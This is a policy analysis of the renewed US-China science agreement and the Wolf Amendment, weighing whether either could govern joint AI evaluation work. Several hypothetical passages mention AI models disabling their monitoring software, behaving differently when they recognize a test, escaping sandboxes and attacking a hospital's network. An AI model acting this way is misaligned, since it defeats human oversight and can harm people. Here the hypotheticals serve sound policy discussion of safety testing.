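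The renewed STA covers only work between the two governments. This may change less in the United States than in China. Seligsohn and Kennedy explain that American officials had always thought the agreement governed only their own agencies' work, whereas the Chinese government saw it as supporting scientific cooperation in general. A Chinese university president deciding whether to approve a visit from an American laboratory could treat the old agreement as evidence that Beijing approved of such visits. The renewed agreement offers less reassurance. Seligsohn and Kennedy suggest that universities could announce that they will still follow the STA's principles, which would take little effort but would not make either government responsible for them.

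The second limit is to basic research, which ordinarily means work that seeks new knowledge without a particular use in mind. Officials evidently include some practical monitoring as well. A State Department official, speaking anonymously, gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the agreement covers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review (Lan, 2024), also lists data on influenza and air quality. Agencies collect much of this information to warn people about epidemics and smog.

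Even if critical and emerging technologies had not come up in 2024, AI evaluation would be an awkward fit for the STA. An agency that wanted to discuss AI testing under the agreement would have to explain why this was basic research, and whether a particular model will help a hacker is a practical question about a particular product. The 1979 text would have suited AI testing better, since its list of permitted activities included "joint research, development and testing".

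To start a project, an agency must persuade other US agencies as well as its Chinese partner. The South China Morning Post reported that the State Department had announced stronger interagency review of current and future cooperation. According to Cohen, this means technological work is cleared in advance. Unlike NASA, however, the agency doesn't have to certify that there is "no risk". The State Department's stated aim was that cooperation "benefits the United States and minimizes risks", so reviewers can accept a small risk for a large benefit.

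Congress has required similar oversight before. According to the Congressional Research Service, a defence law for fiscal year 2003 required the president to set up an interagency process and a repository for science agreements with China. The State, Defense and Commerce departments and the CIA also had to report every two years on how the STA benefited China's economy and military. Congress repealed the reporting requirement in 2016. The review announced in 2024 is the executive branch's own, and none of the published descriptions mentions a report to Congress.

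### Does the agreement itself exclude AI?

The State Department said, "This Agreement does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies." Taken literally, this sentence describes what the agreement helps people do without forbidding anything, and it covers only the development of these technologies, not all work that involves them.

The wording became stronger as reporters repeated it. Hammer (2024), in *Landmark US-China science pact renewed in rare bright spot for relations*, reported the department as saying that the agreement does not cover *research on* critical or emerging technologies. McKenzie wrote that the agreement "explicitly excludes" work related to developing them, but noted that its text was not yet public, so she must have relied on the department's description.

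The mention of AI comes from an Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. The story attributes its sentence about critical and emerging technologies to the department. The next sentence adds that these include technologies related to AI and quantum computing, but the story does not attribute it to anyone. It appears in full in a reprint, The Watch's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. The explanation is fair, because the US government does count AI among these technologies, but the reporters may have added it themselves. Beijing Review also reported that the agreement leaves AI out, which suggests the exclusion was no secret in China, though the magazine could have taken it from American coverage.

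These versions would affect the earthquake project differently. Suppose one of the American seismologists uses a machine-learning program to pick out small tremors from the noise. The State Department's wording wouldn't restrict her, because she isn't developing AI. If the agreement excluded all "technologies related to" AI, a cautious reviewer could tell her not to use the program on the project.

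The two commentaries written after publication do not settle whether the treaty text excludes AI, because neither quotes the scope clause or any sentence that names AI. CSIS lists three key changes (the narrower scope, the safety of researchers and the data annex) and describes the narrower scope in terms of government work and the hard sciences. An exclusion of AI would have been an obvious change to mention, particularly as Seligsohn and Kennedy go on to argue that working with China would help the United States advance in AI. Cohen, however, writes that the revision narrows cooperation "to avoid collaborating on sensitive technologies". The same sentence mentions the advance review within the US government, so the limit might operate through that review rather than through a list that China accepted.

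It is well established that the US government does not regard the STA as a way to help China develop AI, but this does not show that the two countries agreed to exclude AI from their scientific cooperation. If the limit is in the agreement's text, changing it would take both governments, but if it exists only in American statements and procedures, China has made no promise about it and Washington could relax it without asking Beijing.

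For now the difference has little practical effect. Both sides must consent to every project under the STA, and American reviewers can refuse any that they think would help China with AI. The difference matters more to someone drafting a similar agreement for AI evaluation, because a tester could not tell from the words "does not facilitate the development" what she may discuss.

### Who is protected from an exit ban

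CSIS reports that American negotiators wanted the new terms on personal safety because they were concerned about American scholars doing fieldwork in China. The agreement now calls for the "safety, well-being and fair treatment" of scientists who take part in cooperation. It adds that neither side should "arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten or intimidate" a person, or impose an exit ban, in connection with activities under the agreement. An exit ban is an order that stops someone leaving a country, and a foreigner in China may learn of one only at the airport.

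This promise uses the weak verb "should", and a government that detained a scientist could also evade it by denying that the detention was arbitrary or connected with her research. For example, if the police stopped an American hydrologist from leaving China because of a dispute over her landlord's debts, Chinese officials could say that the case had nothing to do with the STA.

A bigger problem is that the promise applies to activities under the STA, which no longer covers universities. An anthropologist from an American university who interviews villagers on her own grant therefore seems to fall outside it, although fears for scholars like her were the reason for the change. A government scientist on an official visit is covered, but her agency and embassy already know where she is. Cohen raises a related objection, that private participants are often more vulnerable than government ones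 in politically difficult times.

The renewal also kept Article 7 of the 1979 agreement, changing only "Contracting Party" to "Party", though Seligsohn and Kennedy present the clause as part of the same improvement. It commits each side to use "its best efforts" to let the other's people and equipment enter and leave promptly, and to provide access to relevant places, institutions, data and materials. Because the clause requires only best efforts, a government that fails to provide access can usually say that it tried. The Congressional Research Service's account of the years between the two agreements does not suggest that the clause achieved much. China reportedly withheld influenza strains that the United States needed for vaccines, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan.

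### Data and inventions

The new data annex is meant to improve on this record. It covers transparency and reciprocity, the principle that each side should get access comparable to what it gives. CSIS describes it as an optional mechanism for agencies to exchange government data. If the American seismologists released their readings while their Chinese colleagues withheld theirs, the Americans could cite the annex but would not necessarily get the data.

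China's 2021 Data Security Law has made it harder to work with data there, and the annex does not change that. Cooperation under the STA remains subject to "the laws and regulations in each country", so a Chinese agency could refuse to hand over the readings on the grounds that the law forbids it. Cohen points out that American federal and state rules on data are changing too, and that someone needs to check the annex against both.

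On inventions, the 2024 negotiators built on the September 2018 annex, whose rules are more precise than most of the STA. Each side owns what its own people create, and both own what they create together. Each may use a project's inventions within its own territory and let others use them there. The two sides negotiate rights in other countries and can take into account who contributed what.

If an American engineer and a Chinese engineer design an earthquake sensor together, the United States could therefore license it to American manufacturers and China could license it to Chinese ones, but the two countries would have to negotiate over sales in a third country such as Chile. Read literally, the rule on domestic use also covers an invention the American engineer made alone during the project. The United States would own that invention, but China could still use it in China unless the agencies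 had agreed otherwise.

The 2018 annex also requires the side that employs an inventor to tell the other promptly about the invention, and lets either side ask to delay publication, normally by no more than six months. If one side thinks a project will produce something the other's law doesn't protect, the two sides must discuss it at once, and either can end the project after three months without agreement. Other disputes go to arbitration only if both sides consent. The State Department said the 2024 renewal strengthened dispute resolution, but neither commentary explains how.

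One of these rules could be useful for AI evaluation. It requires each side to protect information that the other has marked "business-confidential", meaning information that is not generally known and gives its holder an economic benefit or competitive advantage. A company's test results on an unreleased model would probably qualify. The annex promises protection in accordance with the laws and practices of the country that receives the results, so how well they are protected depends on that country's law.

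### Cohen's objections to the wording

Cohen's most technical complaint concerns the Chinese translation and stems from an old conflict between the STA and Chinese law. Under China's technology import regulations, an improvement to imported technology used to belong to whoever made it. Since that party was usually Chinese when the work was done in China, the rule tended to give the improvement to the Chinese side, regardless of any sharing terms in the STA. The regulations also made the foreign supplier liable if the technology infringed someone else's rights. The United States challenged the regulations at the World Trade Organization in March 2018, and China revised them a year later.

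The English text of the renewed STA makes cooperation subject to each country's "laws and regulations". In Chinese law, regulations in this sense come from the State Council, China's cabinet. According to China IPR, the Chinese text instead uses *guiding* (规定), which Cohen translates as "enactment" and which refers to a lower kind of rule that does not bind the courts. He fears that a Chinese ministry could use such a rule to restore the old terms on ownership and liability without going to the State Council.

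Cohen is right that the two versions should match, especially since the 1979 and 2018 texts make English and Chinese equally authentic, so neither prevails. It is less certain how much damage the mistake could do. Cohen told a reader of the blog that the STA is a low-level agreement that ranks below Chinese laws and regulations. If so, the State Council could override it even if the translation were perfect, and the error mainly increases the number of bodies that might try. The 2018 annex also provides that rules on inbound technology licensing "shall not impede" either side from obtaining its rights under the annex. An American agency could cite that clause against a ministry, although it might have to argue the point in a Chinese court.

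Cohen also criticizes the renewal for not addressing rules from 1986 that require Chinese scholars abroad to tell their embassy about potentially patentable inventions in certain circumstances. Another omission he criticizes is China's practice of allowing anonymous patent filings, which he believes makes it easier to turn someone else's trade secret into a patent. If a visiting researcher took the design of the new sensor home and a patent application for it appeared without an inventor's name, the American engineers would find it hard to prove where the design had come from.

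The renewed STA also has no provision for the two governments to exchange information about patents from joint work. This omission seems strange, since much of the criticism of earlier versions was about patents. A China Daily contributor hoped, in *Renewed science agreement secures stable future for all*, that the governments would still add such oversight, for example by tracking co-authored papers, co-invented patents and products that reach the market. Without it, the governments will have no agreed count of what the cooperation produced when the STA comes up for renewal in 2029.

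### Little sign of activity

Neither government has given the renewed agreement much publicity. In May 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) published a survey of scientific exchanges between the two countries. It describes the STA as narrower but continuing, and mentions public health, environmental science and disaster prevention as fields the exchanges still cover, but it names no project under the renewed agreement.

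The events that CGTN does name are mostly educational. For example, students from Yale and Renmin University took part in an AI-themed program in Beijing in March 2026, and teachers from both countries discussed robotics and AI literacy in Quanzhou in April. Researchers and industry representatives have also held unofficial talks on AI safety. None of these activities requires the STA, and most would fall outside its new scope because the participants are not government agencies.

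Cooperation between the governments fell sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic, and CSIS described it in 2025 as still "highly constrained". Seligsohn and Kennedy blame expanding export controls in both countries, cuts to American research budgets and the STA's narrower scope. The National Institutes of Health has also stopped its grantees from passing money to foreign collaborators. An agency could still be working with its Chinese counterpart under one of the older protocols without public notice, since ordinary data exchanges rarely make the news.

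## The case for exclusion and the case for a scoped agreement

Nearly everyone in this debate would let American agencies have some contact with China but limit what they share. Frank Wolf's clause allows multilateral meetings, and the STA's supporters accept export controls. The two sides disagree about whether officials can reliably tell a safe exchange from a harmful one, and whether those officials will keep to the limits. People who doubt both will prefer a ban, and those who are more confident will prefer a list of permitted subjects with conditions.

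### Why Wolf wanted a ban

In autumn 2010, Wolf learned from the press that NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, was about to spend a week in China to discuss cooperation in space. Wolf wrote to him on 5 October that NASA had "no business cooperating with the Chinese regime on human spaceflight", according to Physics Today's *US congressman voices opposition to NASA chief's China visit* (2010). He wrote that China spied on American agencies more aggressively than any other country did, and he accused its aerospace industry of supplying missile technology to Iran and North Korea. Wolf was also troubled that John Holdren, the director of OSTP, had spent 21 days in China over three trips in one year. He thought Congress had heard far too little about what the two men were arranging, and he wrote the ban the following spring.

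Wolf (2011) gave his reasons in *On the Consequences of Sharing American Technology with China*, testimony he placed in the Congressional Record that November. His first reason was that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) led the Chinese space program, so helping the program meant helping the army. He cited a draft report's estimate that the military controlled all but 13 of China's roughly 70 satellites. In May he had told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that there was no reason to expect the PLA to be more benign in space than elsewhere.

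His second reason was espionage. He quoted a Pentagon report that China used its intelligence services, among other means, to get key technologies it could not get through trade or universities.

Much of the testimony was about human rights. Wolf described visiting a Beijing prison in 1991 that held about 40 Tiananmen protesters, and bringing home a pair of socks that prisoners had made for export. He also spoke about jailed bishops and Tibetan monks and nuns who had set themselves on fire. The human rights objection would apply even if no technology leaked. In an article for SpaceNews, a trade publication, he argued that one of the world's worst human rights abusers did not deserve to be "rewarded" with more cooperation.

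At the hearing where Wolf testified, an Obama administration witness said that scientific engagement helped the United States persuade China to change conduct that Washington objected to. Russ Carnahan, a Democrat, called such engagement "indispensable" to American diplomacy, SpaceWar reported. Wolf replied that engagement had failed to change China's political system and had "fueled China's military apparatus".

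Wolf thought officials were already ignoring his limit. In May 2011, less than a month after the ban became law, OSTP took part in the US–China Strategic and Economic Dialogue and a related dialogue on innovation. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, ruled in October that this had broken the law. According to the auditors, OSTP did not deny doing what the clause prohibited. The Justice Department had defended OSTP with a memorandum on whether the clause was constitutional.

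Wolf gave two different accounts of what Holdren had told Congress beforehand. In May, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Rep. Wolf Reaffirms Opposition to Space Cooperation with China*, he said Holdren had told his subcommittee that the administration did not intend to comply. In November he said Holdren had withheld his intention to defy the ban. Holdren may have stated the general position without mentioning the meeting. Either way, OSTP was openly disputing the law, so the episode is weak evidence that officials quietly stretch the scope of what is permitted. It is better evidence that a ban makes violations easy to identify, since the auditors found the clause's meaning "plain" and only had to establish that OSTP took part. But the ban did not stop officials who thought it invalid.

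### The case for exclusion today

The House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, which came out in May 2026 with a foreword by Wolf, extends his argument from the PLA's space program to Chinese research in general. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, is now one of the most prominent supporters of the ban. Together with Wolf's testimony, the case for exclusion has five premises:

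1. Nobody outside China can reliably tell its civilian research from its military research. *Carries over to AI evaluation.*
2. China takes more from open exchange than it gives. *About science in general; carries over only if Chinese testers have little to offer or won't share it.*
3. Officials and researchers who want to cooperate will stretch whatever scope they have. *Carries over.*
4. A plain ban is easier to enforce than a set of conditions. *Carries over.*
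5. Official cooperation rewards a government that abuses its own people. *About all official contact, including AI evaluation.*

The committee's argument about civilian research rests on "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of using civilian research and industry to support its armed forces. The committee cites Chinese directives that encourage scholars abroad to take part-time posts in China, join cooperative research, and file Chinese patents on discoveries they make at foreign institutions. The oldest dates from the Ninth Five-Year Plan, in the late 1990s. These directives are good evidence of what Beijing wants, but not of how often it succeeds or whether a project with a particular institute helped the military. Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, who defended the amendment in the debate that Payload reported, made a similar argument, saying that the military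 is involved in space research at prominent Chinese universities.

This premise may be even stronger for AI than for space. The Shanghai laboratory that an American tester would probably want to meet also builds models, and both a defender and an attacker would want to know how far a model can get into a hospital's network. However, the premise is hard to reconcile with the amendment's allowance for multilateral meetings, which the committee treats as proof that the ban is "targeted". A supporter could reply that including a third country makes a meeting look less like a political favour to Beijing, but including one does not reduce leakage.

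On reciprocity, the committee points out that China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers while its own scientists benefit from open research systems abroad. It also rejects the common argument that contact prevents misunderstandings, because that depends on China being open in return. The case is less clear for AI. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Developers that close to the frontier probably know something worth learning about testing, but they may not share it.

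The committee's main evidence for the claim that people stretch the rules is about universities, which it says put grants, publications and foreign tuition ahead of security. It says leaving them to police themselves is "like letting a defense contractor write its own export-control policy". This doesn't apply directly to CAISI, which doesn't collect tuition, but it would apply to outside experts from universities. In a government dialogue, the pressure to stretch the rules would be more likely to come from political leaders. Once two presidents have announced a series of meetings, the officials who run them need a result from each round, and adding a topic just outside the agreed list is an easy way to get one.

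A ban is easier to check than a scoped agreement because an auditor doesn't have to judge what a project was about. The committee could search a database for papers that acknowledged NASA's support and had only American and Chinese authors. Under a scoped rule, someone would have to read each paper. The search still produced ambiguous cases, such as researchers with posts in two countries and projects that used data from a third. The committee also complains that NASA enforced the ban poorly for years. The advantage of a ban would be greater for conversations about AI testing, because an auditor can use travel records to prove that a meeting took place but not what was said there.

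The human-rights premise applies to AI meetings as much as to space missions, but it also applies to trade talks and summits, which the United States holds with China. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why scientists in particular should stay away.

The Wolf Amendment makes NASA responsible for certifying that an activity is safe, and NASA only has to consult the FBI. Wolf's foreword, the House Select Committee on China and a Washington Examiner editorial calling for a stronger ban, *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026), all wrongly describe the FBI as the certifier. Anyone adapting the amendment for CAISI would have to decide whether CAISI or the FBI should certify, which matters because the FBI has less reason than CAISI to want a meeting to go ahead.

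Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council, who argued for repeal in the same debate as Cheng, thinks the amendment is redundant because export rules such as the International Traffic in Arms Regulations already protect sensitive technology. He pointed out that Apple, Tesla and Nvidia all work with China, while the amendment makes even a small joint project depend on a major change of policy. He also thinks modest cooperation in space could open the way for diplomacy when other relations are tense. Cheng asked whether anyone would bring their own laptop or phone to a meeting in China. An AI tester would have even more reason to worry about this, since her laptop might hold her test software and results.

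### Bills to extend the ban

The three bills in the table would make exclusion permanent or extend it to AI, but none had moved beyond committee as of its last recorded action.

| Bill | Whom it would bind | What it would bar | Exceptions | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H.R. 4360, Frank Wolf Space Security Act** | NASA, OSTP and the National Space Council | Bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, and hosting official visitors | A later law, or certification | Referred to House Science Committee, July 2025 |
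| **S. 321, Senator Hawley's AI bill** | American people, companies and institutions | AI research with Chinese bodies, transfers of AI research information, and trade in AI technology | None for research | Referred to Senate Judiciary Committee, January 2025 |
| **S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act** | US officials who form alliances on AI standards | Membership for entities under Chinese ownership or control | Possible after a finding on China's trade commitments | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, February 2026 |

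H.R. 4360 would change the existing rules least. According to *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*, a summary on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, the bill keeps the current exception procedure and, like Babin's bill, adds the space council. Unlike the annual rider, it has no expiry date, so opponents would have to pass a repeal to end it.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 321 in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap model that alarmed American investors. He argued that every dollar and "gig of data" that goes into Chinese AI will eventually be used against the United States (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025).

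The U.S. Senate bill *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* is much broader than the Wolf Amendment. It would forbid Americans to conduct AI research or development "in collaboration with" any Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. It would also forbid them to transfer "information relating to research" on AI to or from these organizations. The bill defines AI so broadly that the term could cover almost any software that helps someone make a decision.

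Suppose a researcher at an American university emails a colleague at Tsinghua to ask how her team keeps a model from noticing that it is being tested. Under Hawley's bill, the question could be an illegal transfer, and working on the answer together would be illegal collaboration, even if a colleague from Singapore joined them. The university could be fined up to $100 million and the researcher up to $1 million, and both would lose federal funding for five years. The research ban has no exception for published work. The bill names citizens, companies and universities but not federal agencies, so it is unclear whether it would bind CAISI, though the agency's engineers would have reason to worry.

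The bill would also prohibit importing Chinese AI technology. Read literally, this could stop American testers from downloading a Chinese model to check whether it is dangerous, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. The bill has no exception for testing, though Hawley presumably did not intend to block it, and the Commerce Department could perhaps solve the problem in its regulations. The bill does not seem to be advancing. In June 2026, WTFVote's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, another tracking page, still listed the committee referral as the latest action.

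S. 3952 would write CAISI into law. It has sponsors from both parties, according to PolicySoup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Its China clause covers the alliances that American officials would form with like-minded countries to promote US technical standards for AI. PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes bills, explains that entities under Chinese ownership or control could not join until the US Trade Representative reported that China was complying with certain World Trade Organization commitments. Officials would then have to send Congress a detailed justification covering risk and human rights. The trade condition is odd for AI safety, since China could meet it by changing its trade practices without making any model safer.

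Keeping China out of an alliance wouldn't stop CAISI from talking to Chinese testers. But the trade publication MeriTalk reports that the bill would also bar entities controlled by foreign adversaries from using the resources of CAISI's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A ban on using the institute's computers would hardly affect a discussion of methods. But if "resources" included staff time or unpublished test software, the clause could prevent much of what evaluation contacts are meant to achieve.

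A House bill, H.R. 9363, would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department. A June 2026 version from the House Science Committee uses the definition of "covered nation" from defence law, which includes China. Whether that definition excludes anyone depends on the clauses that use it.

The Washington Examiner urges Congress to pass another bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act. It would prohibit anyone who benefits from federally funded research from working with entities on the government's restricted lists, or with people tied to them. Unlike the Wolf Amendment, which excludes a whole country from the work of two agencies, the bill would exclude named institutions across all of science. Its success would depend on how accurate the lists were.

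### The case for a scoped agreement

The State Department defended the 2024 renewal as "one way in which the United States is responsibly managing strategic competition" with China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and China renew science and tech pact* (2024). It did not claim to trust China. An official said in the same announcement that the United States still had "significant concerns" about China's science strategies. The department's case, and that of Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy at CSIS, has four premises:

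1. Contact gives Americans knowledge of Chinese work. *Carries over to AI evaluation.*
2. Written terms protect Americans better than no terms. *Carries over, if someone writes terms that cover AI.*
3. Some dangers threaten both countries, so each gains when the other handles them well. *Carries over.*
4. American science advances faster with strong Chinese partners. *About science in general.*

Seligsohn and Kennedy argue that China has become a scientific peer and that the United States needs access to the best science in any country. They say cooperation would speed up American progress in fields including AI. This argument suits AI evaluation poorly because it treats progress as the benefit, and Wolf's successors would reply that China would progress faster too. A tester who wants to reassure Congress would do better to say that the exchange won't help either side build stronger models.

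Their argument about knowledge is more useful here. They write that the United States renewed the agreement partly so that it would not be "blind to scientific developments in China". American evaluators could learn a lot from the questions that Chinese testers ask. If a team in Shanghai asked how to stop a model from disabling the software that monitors it, the Americans might guess that one of the team's models had tried to do so. Chinese testers could learn from American questions in the same way. Cheng doubts that Beijing would be open enough for this to work. He thinks that it values transparency less than the Soviet Union did, and that Cold War cooperation with Moscow in space is therefore a poor precedent.

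How well an agreement's terms protect each country depends on who enforces them. VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation* describes the safeguards under the renewed STA. An agency such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration proposes a project, the State Department reviews it, and the White House leads a wider review. If either country breaks the terms, a dispute procedure begins, and a termination clause allows proposed projects to be cancelled for "bad faith action". Without an agreement, agencies would have to negotiate safeguards like these for each project or go without them.

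Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, challenged this argument in an exchange with Mark Cohen on China IPR. He asked why the United States should stay in the agreement if China's cabinet wasn't serious about doing it the right way. Cohen replied that a ministry had probably negotiated the agreement, and that a ministry's approval is often far easier to get than the cabinet's. His main concern was how the two governments would monitor compliance. Terms for AI testing would have the same weakness if the ministry that signed them couldn't bind other ministries.

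Seligsohn and Kennedy's best example of a shared danger is influenza. The virus crosses borders, and joint surveillance has helped scientists choose what goes into the seasonal vaccine. AI agents can cross borders too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace applied this reasoning to testing at a Brookings Institution event in October 2026. According to China Daily, he said that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without requiring either country to accept binding limits. His examples were how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a system, how to test models that behave differently once they recognize a test, and how to build a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that a model can't escape. A model that escaped from a badly built sandbox in Shanghai could reach American networks within minutes, so the United States has some interest in the quality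 of Chinese sandboxes.

Critics of the STA say that a project on a harmless subject can still be harmful. In June 2023, Representative Elise Stefanik and other lawmakers urged the State Department not to renew the agreement. One of their examples was joint work between the US Agriculture Department and Chinese entities involving technology that analyzes drone images to manage irrigation. Software that finds dry patches in a field might also help find vehicles. The 2024 terms rely on reviewers to notice such uses, which is a real difficulty for AI evaluation because almost every tool in that field has a second use.

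Representative Andy Barr objected that the agreement had allowed "the greatest outpouring of American scientific and technology expertise in history", according to Hammer. Moolenaar and 13 other Republicans wrote to the secretary of state the night before the signing, accusing the Biden administration of trying to constrain its successor. Seligsohn doubted that the next administration would have renewed the agreement at all, and thought some of the safeguards were meant to make it acceptable to Trump's officials. That makes it harder to tell which safeguards the negotiators themselves thought necessary.

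### What Chinese officials and scholars want

The Chinese foreign ministry welcomed the renewal without discussing what it left out. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said it would advance technology in both countries and help them work together on global challenges, according to Global Times' *Extension of US-China science and technology agreement boosts tech progress* (2024). During his visit to Washington in September 2026, President Xi similarly called for continued dialogue on AI and joint efforts to prevent its misuse.

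Li Zheng of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, argued that Washington had become more suspicious of cooperation as China caught up scientifically. Hammer reported that Li still wanted the two countries to do more together in non-sensitive areas, such as climate change and vaccines. His position is close to the American case for a scoped agreement, and it suggests that a Chinese official might be as reluctant as an American one to include AI in such an agreement. Another Chinese commentator was more scornful, comparing America's "small yard with a high fence", its policy of guarding a few technologies closely, to sitting in a well and looking at the sky.

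These statements favour contact in principle but do not specify what Chinese laboratories would disclose about their tests, which an American worried about reciprocity would want to know first.

### Two other views

Cohen calls the 2024 science agreement a "narrow and weak bridge", though better than no framework at all. He proposes an office drawn from the State Department, OSTP and the US Patent and Trademark Office to negotiate science agreements, review their results, and write model texts for use with many countries. He would also have included private companies in the 2024 agreement. Including them is especially relevant to AI, because companies build the most advanced American models and know most about how they behave before release. A government-only arrangement for AI evaluation would exclude the companies or bring them in as advisers with no protection of their own.

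The other view is that AI talks should stay limited to incident notices and general dialogue, at least for now. Most of the specialists who spoke to VOA were predicting this outcome rather than recommending it. Chris McGuire reasoned that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to cooperate. He still thought dialogue could build some confidence. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected notices to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

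At the Brookings event, Chan proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding more over time. He also thought the talks should be official, because a "green light from the top" would allow people in China to take part. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong model because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

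One argument for limiting the talks to notices is that a notice reveals less than an exchange on methods. This is true of a message that an escaped agent is attacking a hospital's network. But the other government will immediately want to know how the agent got out and how to stop it, and a useful answer may describe both the sandbox and its flaw. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Under a notice-only arrangement, officials might have to decide what to disclose in the middle of an emergency, with no terms agreed beforehand.

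### Questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions that evidence could help answer:

1. **Do bans reduce leakage?** Supporters of exclusion expect fewer meetings to give China fewer chances to learn. Hart thinks export rules already do this job, and it is also possible that China would rely more on espionage if it lost access to open research. The House Select Committee on China notes that most other federal agencies have no such ban, so one could in principle compare their losses with NASA's. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that agencies do different work and that nobody detects every leak.

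2. **Can testing be kept apart from development?** Two teams can compare test methods without exchanging a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces and that someone would need to run a copy. But a tester who finds a better way to draw out a model's full abilities has also found a way to make it more useful. Sheehan's case for exchanges needs at least some methods that improve safety without giving much of this help.

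3. **Can either arrangement last?** Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment every year under both parties, and Payload reported that the leaders of the space committees in both chambers support it. The STA has lasted since 1979, but it lapsed for more than three months in 2024. In April 2025, Cohen noted press reports that the State Department planned to close the office responsible for bilateral science agreements.

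## What the record shows about leakage and lost science

Supporters of the Wolf Amendment believe it keeps American technology out of China, while supporters of the STA believe cooperation gives the United States knowledge it would otherwise lack. Both sides have evidence, but most of it is counts and examples with nothing to compare them to.

### How the House committee counted NASA's papers

The most detailed evidence about the ban is in the May 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China. Its staff searched Dimensions, a commercial database of scientific papers, for papers since 2015 that acknowledged NASA and had authors in the United States and China but nowhere else. They left out papers with very long author lists, because any two of the hundreds of authors on a physics paper may not have worked together.

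The search found more than 2,000 papers. Staff then checked the authors and acknowledgements by hand and removed papers that had only used NASA's public data. That left "hundreds" that acknowledged NASA funding or cited a NASA grant, and the committee regards each as a potential violation.

The committee never gives an exact figure. Its notes also describe the search inconsistently, with a limit of 25 authors in one place and 10 in another, so an outsider would struggle to repeat the count. A bigger weakness is that the search begins four years after the ban became law, so it can't show whether joint papers became rarer after 2011. Without the total number of papers NASA funded, it also can't show how common joint papers were.

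The committee says many of the papers involved China's "defense research and industrial base", but it gives no total for these either. It describes five examples in detail.

| Year | American side | Chinese side | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | University of Texas at Austin, Arizona State University | Beihang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Algorithms for making decisions in sequence |
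| **2023** | Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University | Institute of Mechanics, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Simulating the flow of fluids |
| **2020** | NASA's Goddard center, a Princeton laboratory, two universities | Harbin Institute of Technology | Plasma physics |
| **2020** | Louisiana State University | Harbin Institute of Technology | Gene sequencing |
| **2020** | South Dakota State University | Northwestern Polytechnical University | Carbon-based solar cells |

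Some of these partners would worry almost anyone. Since 2001, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical have been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations. The Institute of Mechanics runs a hypersonic wind tunnel, and the paper with Embry-Riddle was about fluid dynamics. The Harbin papers are less clear because Harbin joined the list only in 2020, the year both appeared, so the authors may have done the work before then.

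The committee's broad definition of a defence-linked institution includes any university that China's defence-industry regulator helps to run. Peking University is one of them, so a paper on air pollution written with a chemist there could count as work with China's defence base.

### What co-authorship proves

The amendment restricts what NASA's money pays for, and a list of authors is only indirect evidence of how the money was spent. The committee argues that when a paper lists NASA funding and has only American and Chinese authors, there is a "strong presumption" that the grant paid for the joint work. This is a good reason to investigate, but the committee itself calls the papers "potential" violations.

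Some of them have innocent explanations. Ropes & Gray's *U.S. House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that a young researcher might do all her work in the United States and then take a job in China before the paper appears. She would list both employers, so the paper would look like a collaboration between them. Another scientist might spend half his time on a NASA grant and the other half on an unrelated project with a Chinese partner. The committee doesn't address the second possibility.

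One of the committee's examples is a 2026 paper on using machine learning for high-frequency trading, which is hard to explain as space research. Its authors are at Baylor University and two Chinese universities. The paper cites a NASA grant that went to the University of Michigan, but none of its authors are at Michigan. The committee suggests that the Baylor author may have had a share of the grant. If so, NASA may have paid for work with Chinese universities on stock trading, or the author may simply have listed every grant he had.

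Ropes & Gray also criticizes NASA's guidance that the ban covers Chinese universities, which the firm thinks the law's wording does not directly support. NASA first included this in its guidebook for grant applicants in February 2021, but it had already treated Chinese universities as covered in its 2012 circular. In its public answers to common questions, NASA also counts a paper written only by American and Chinese researchers as bilateral. The committee says these answers date from at least March 2013, so a university would find it hard to argue in 2025 that it had never been told of NASA's position.

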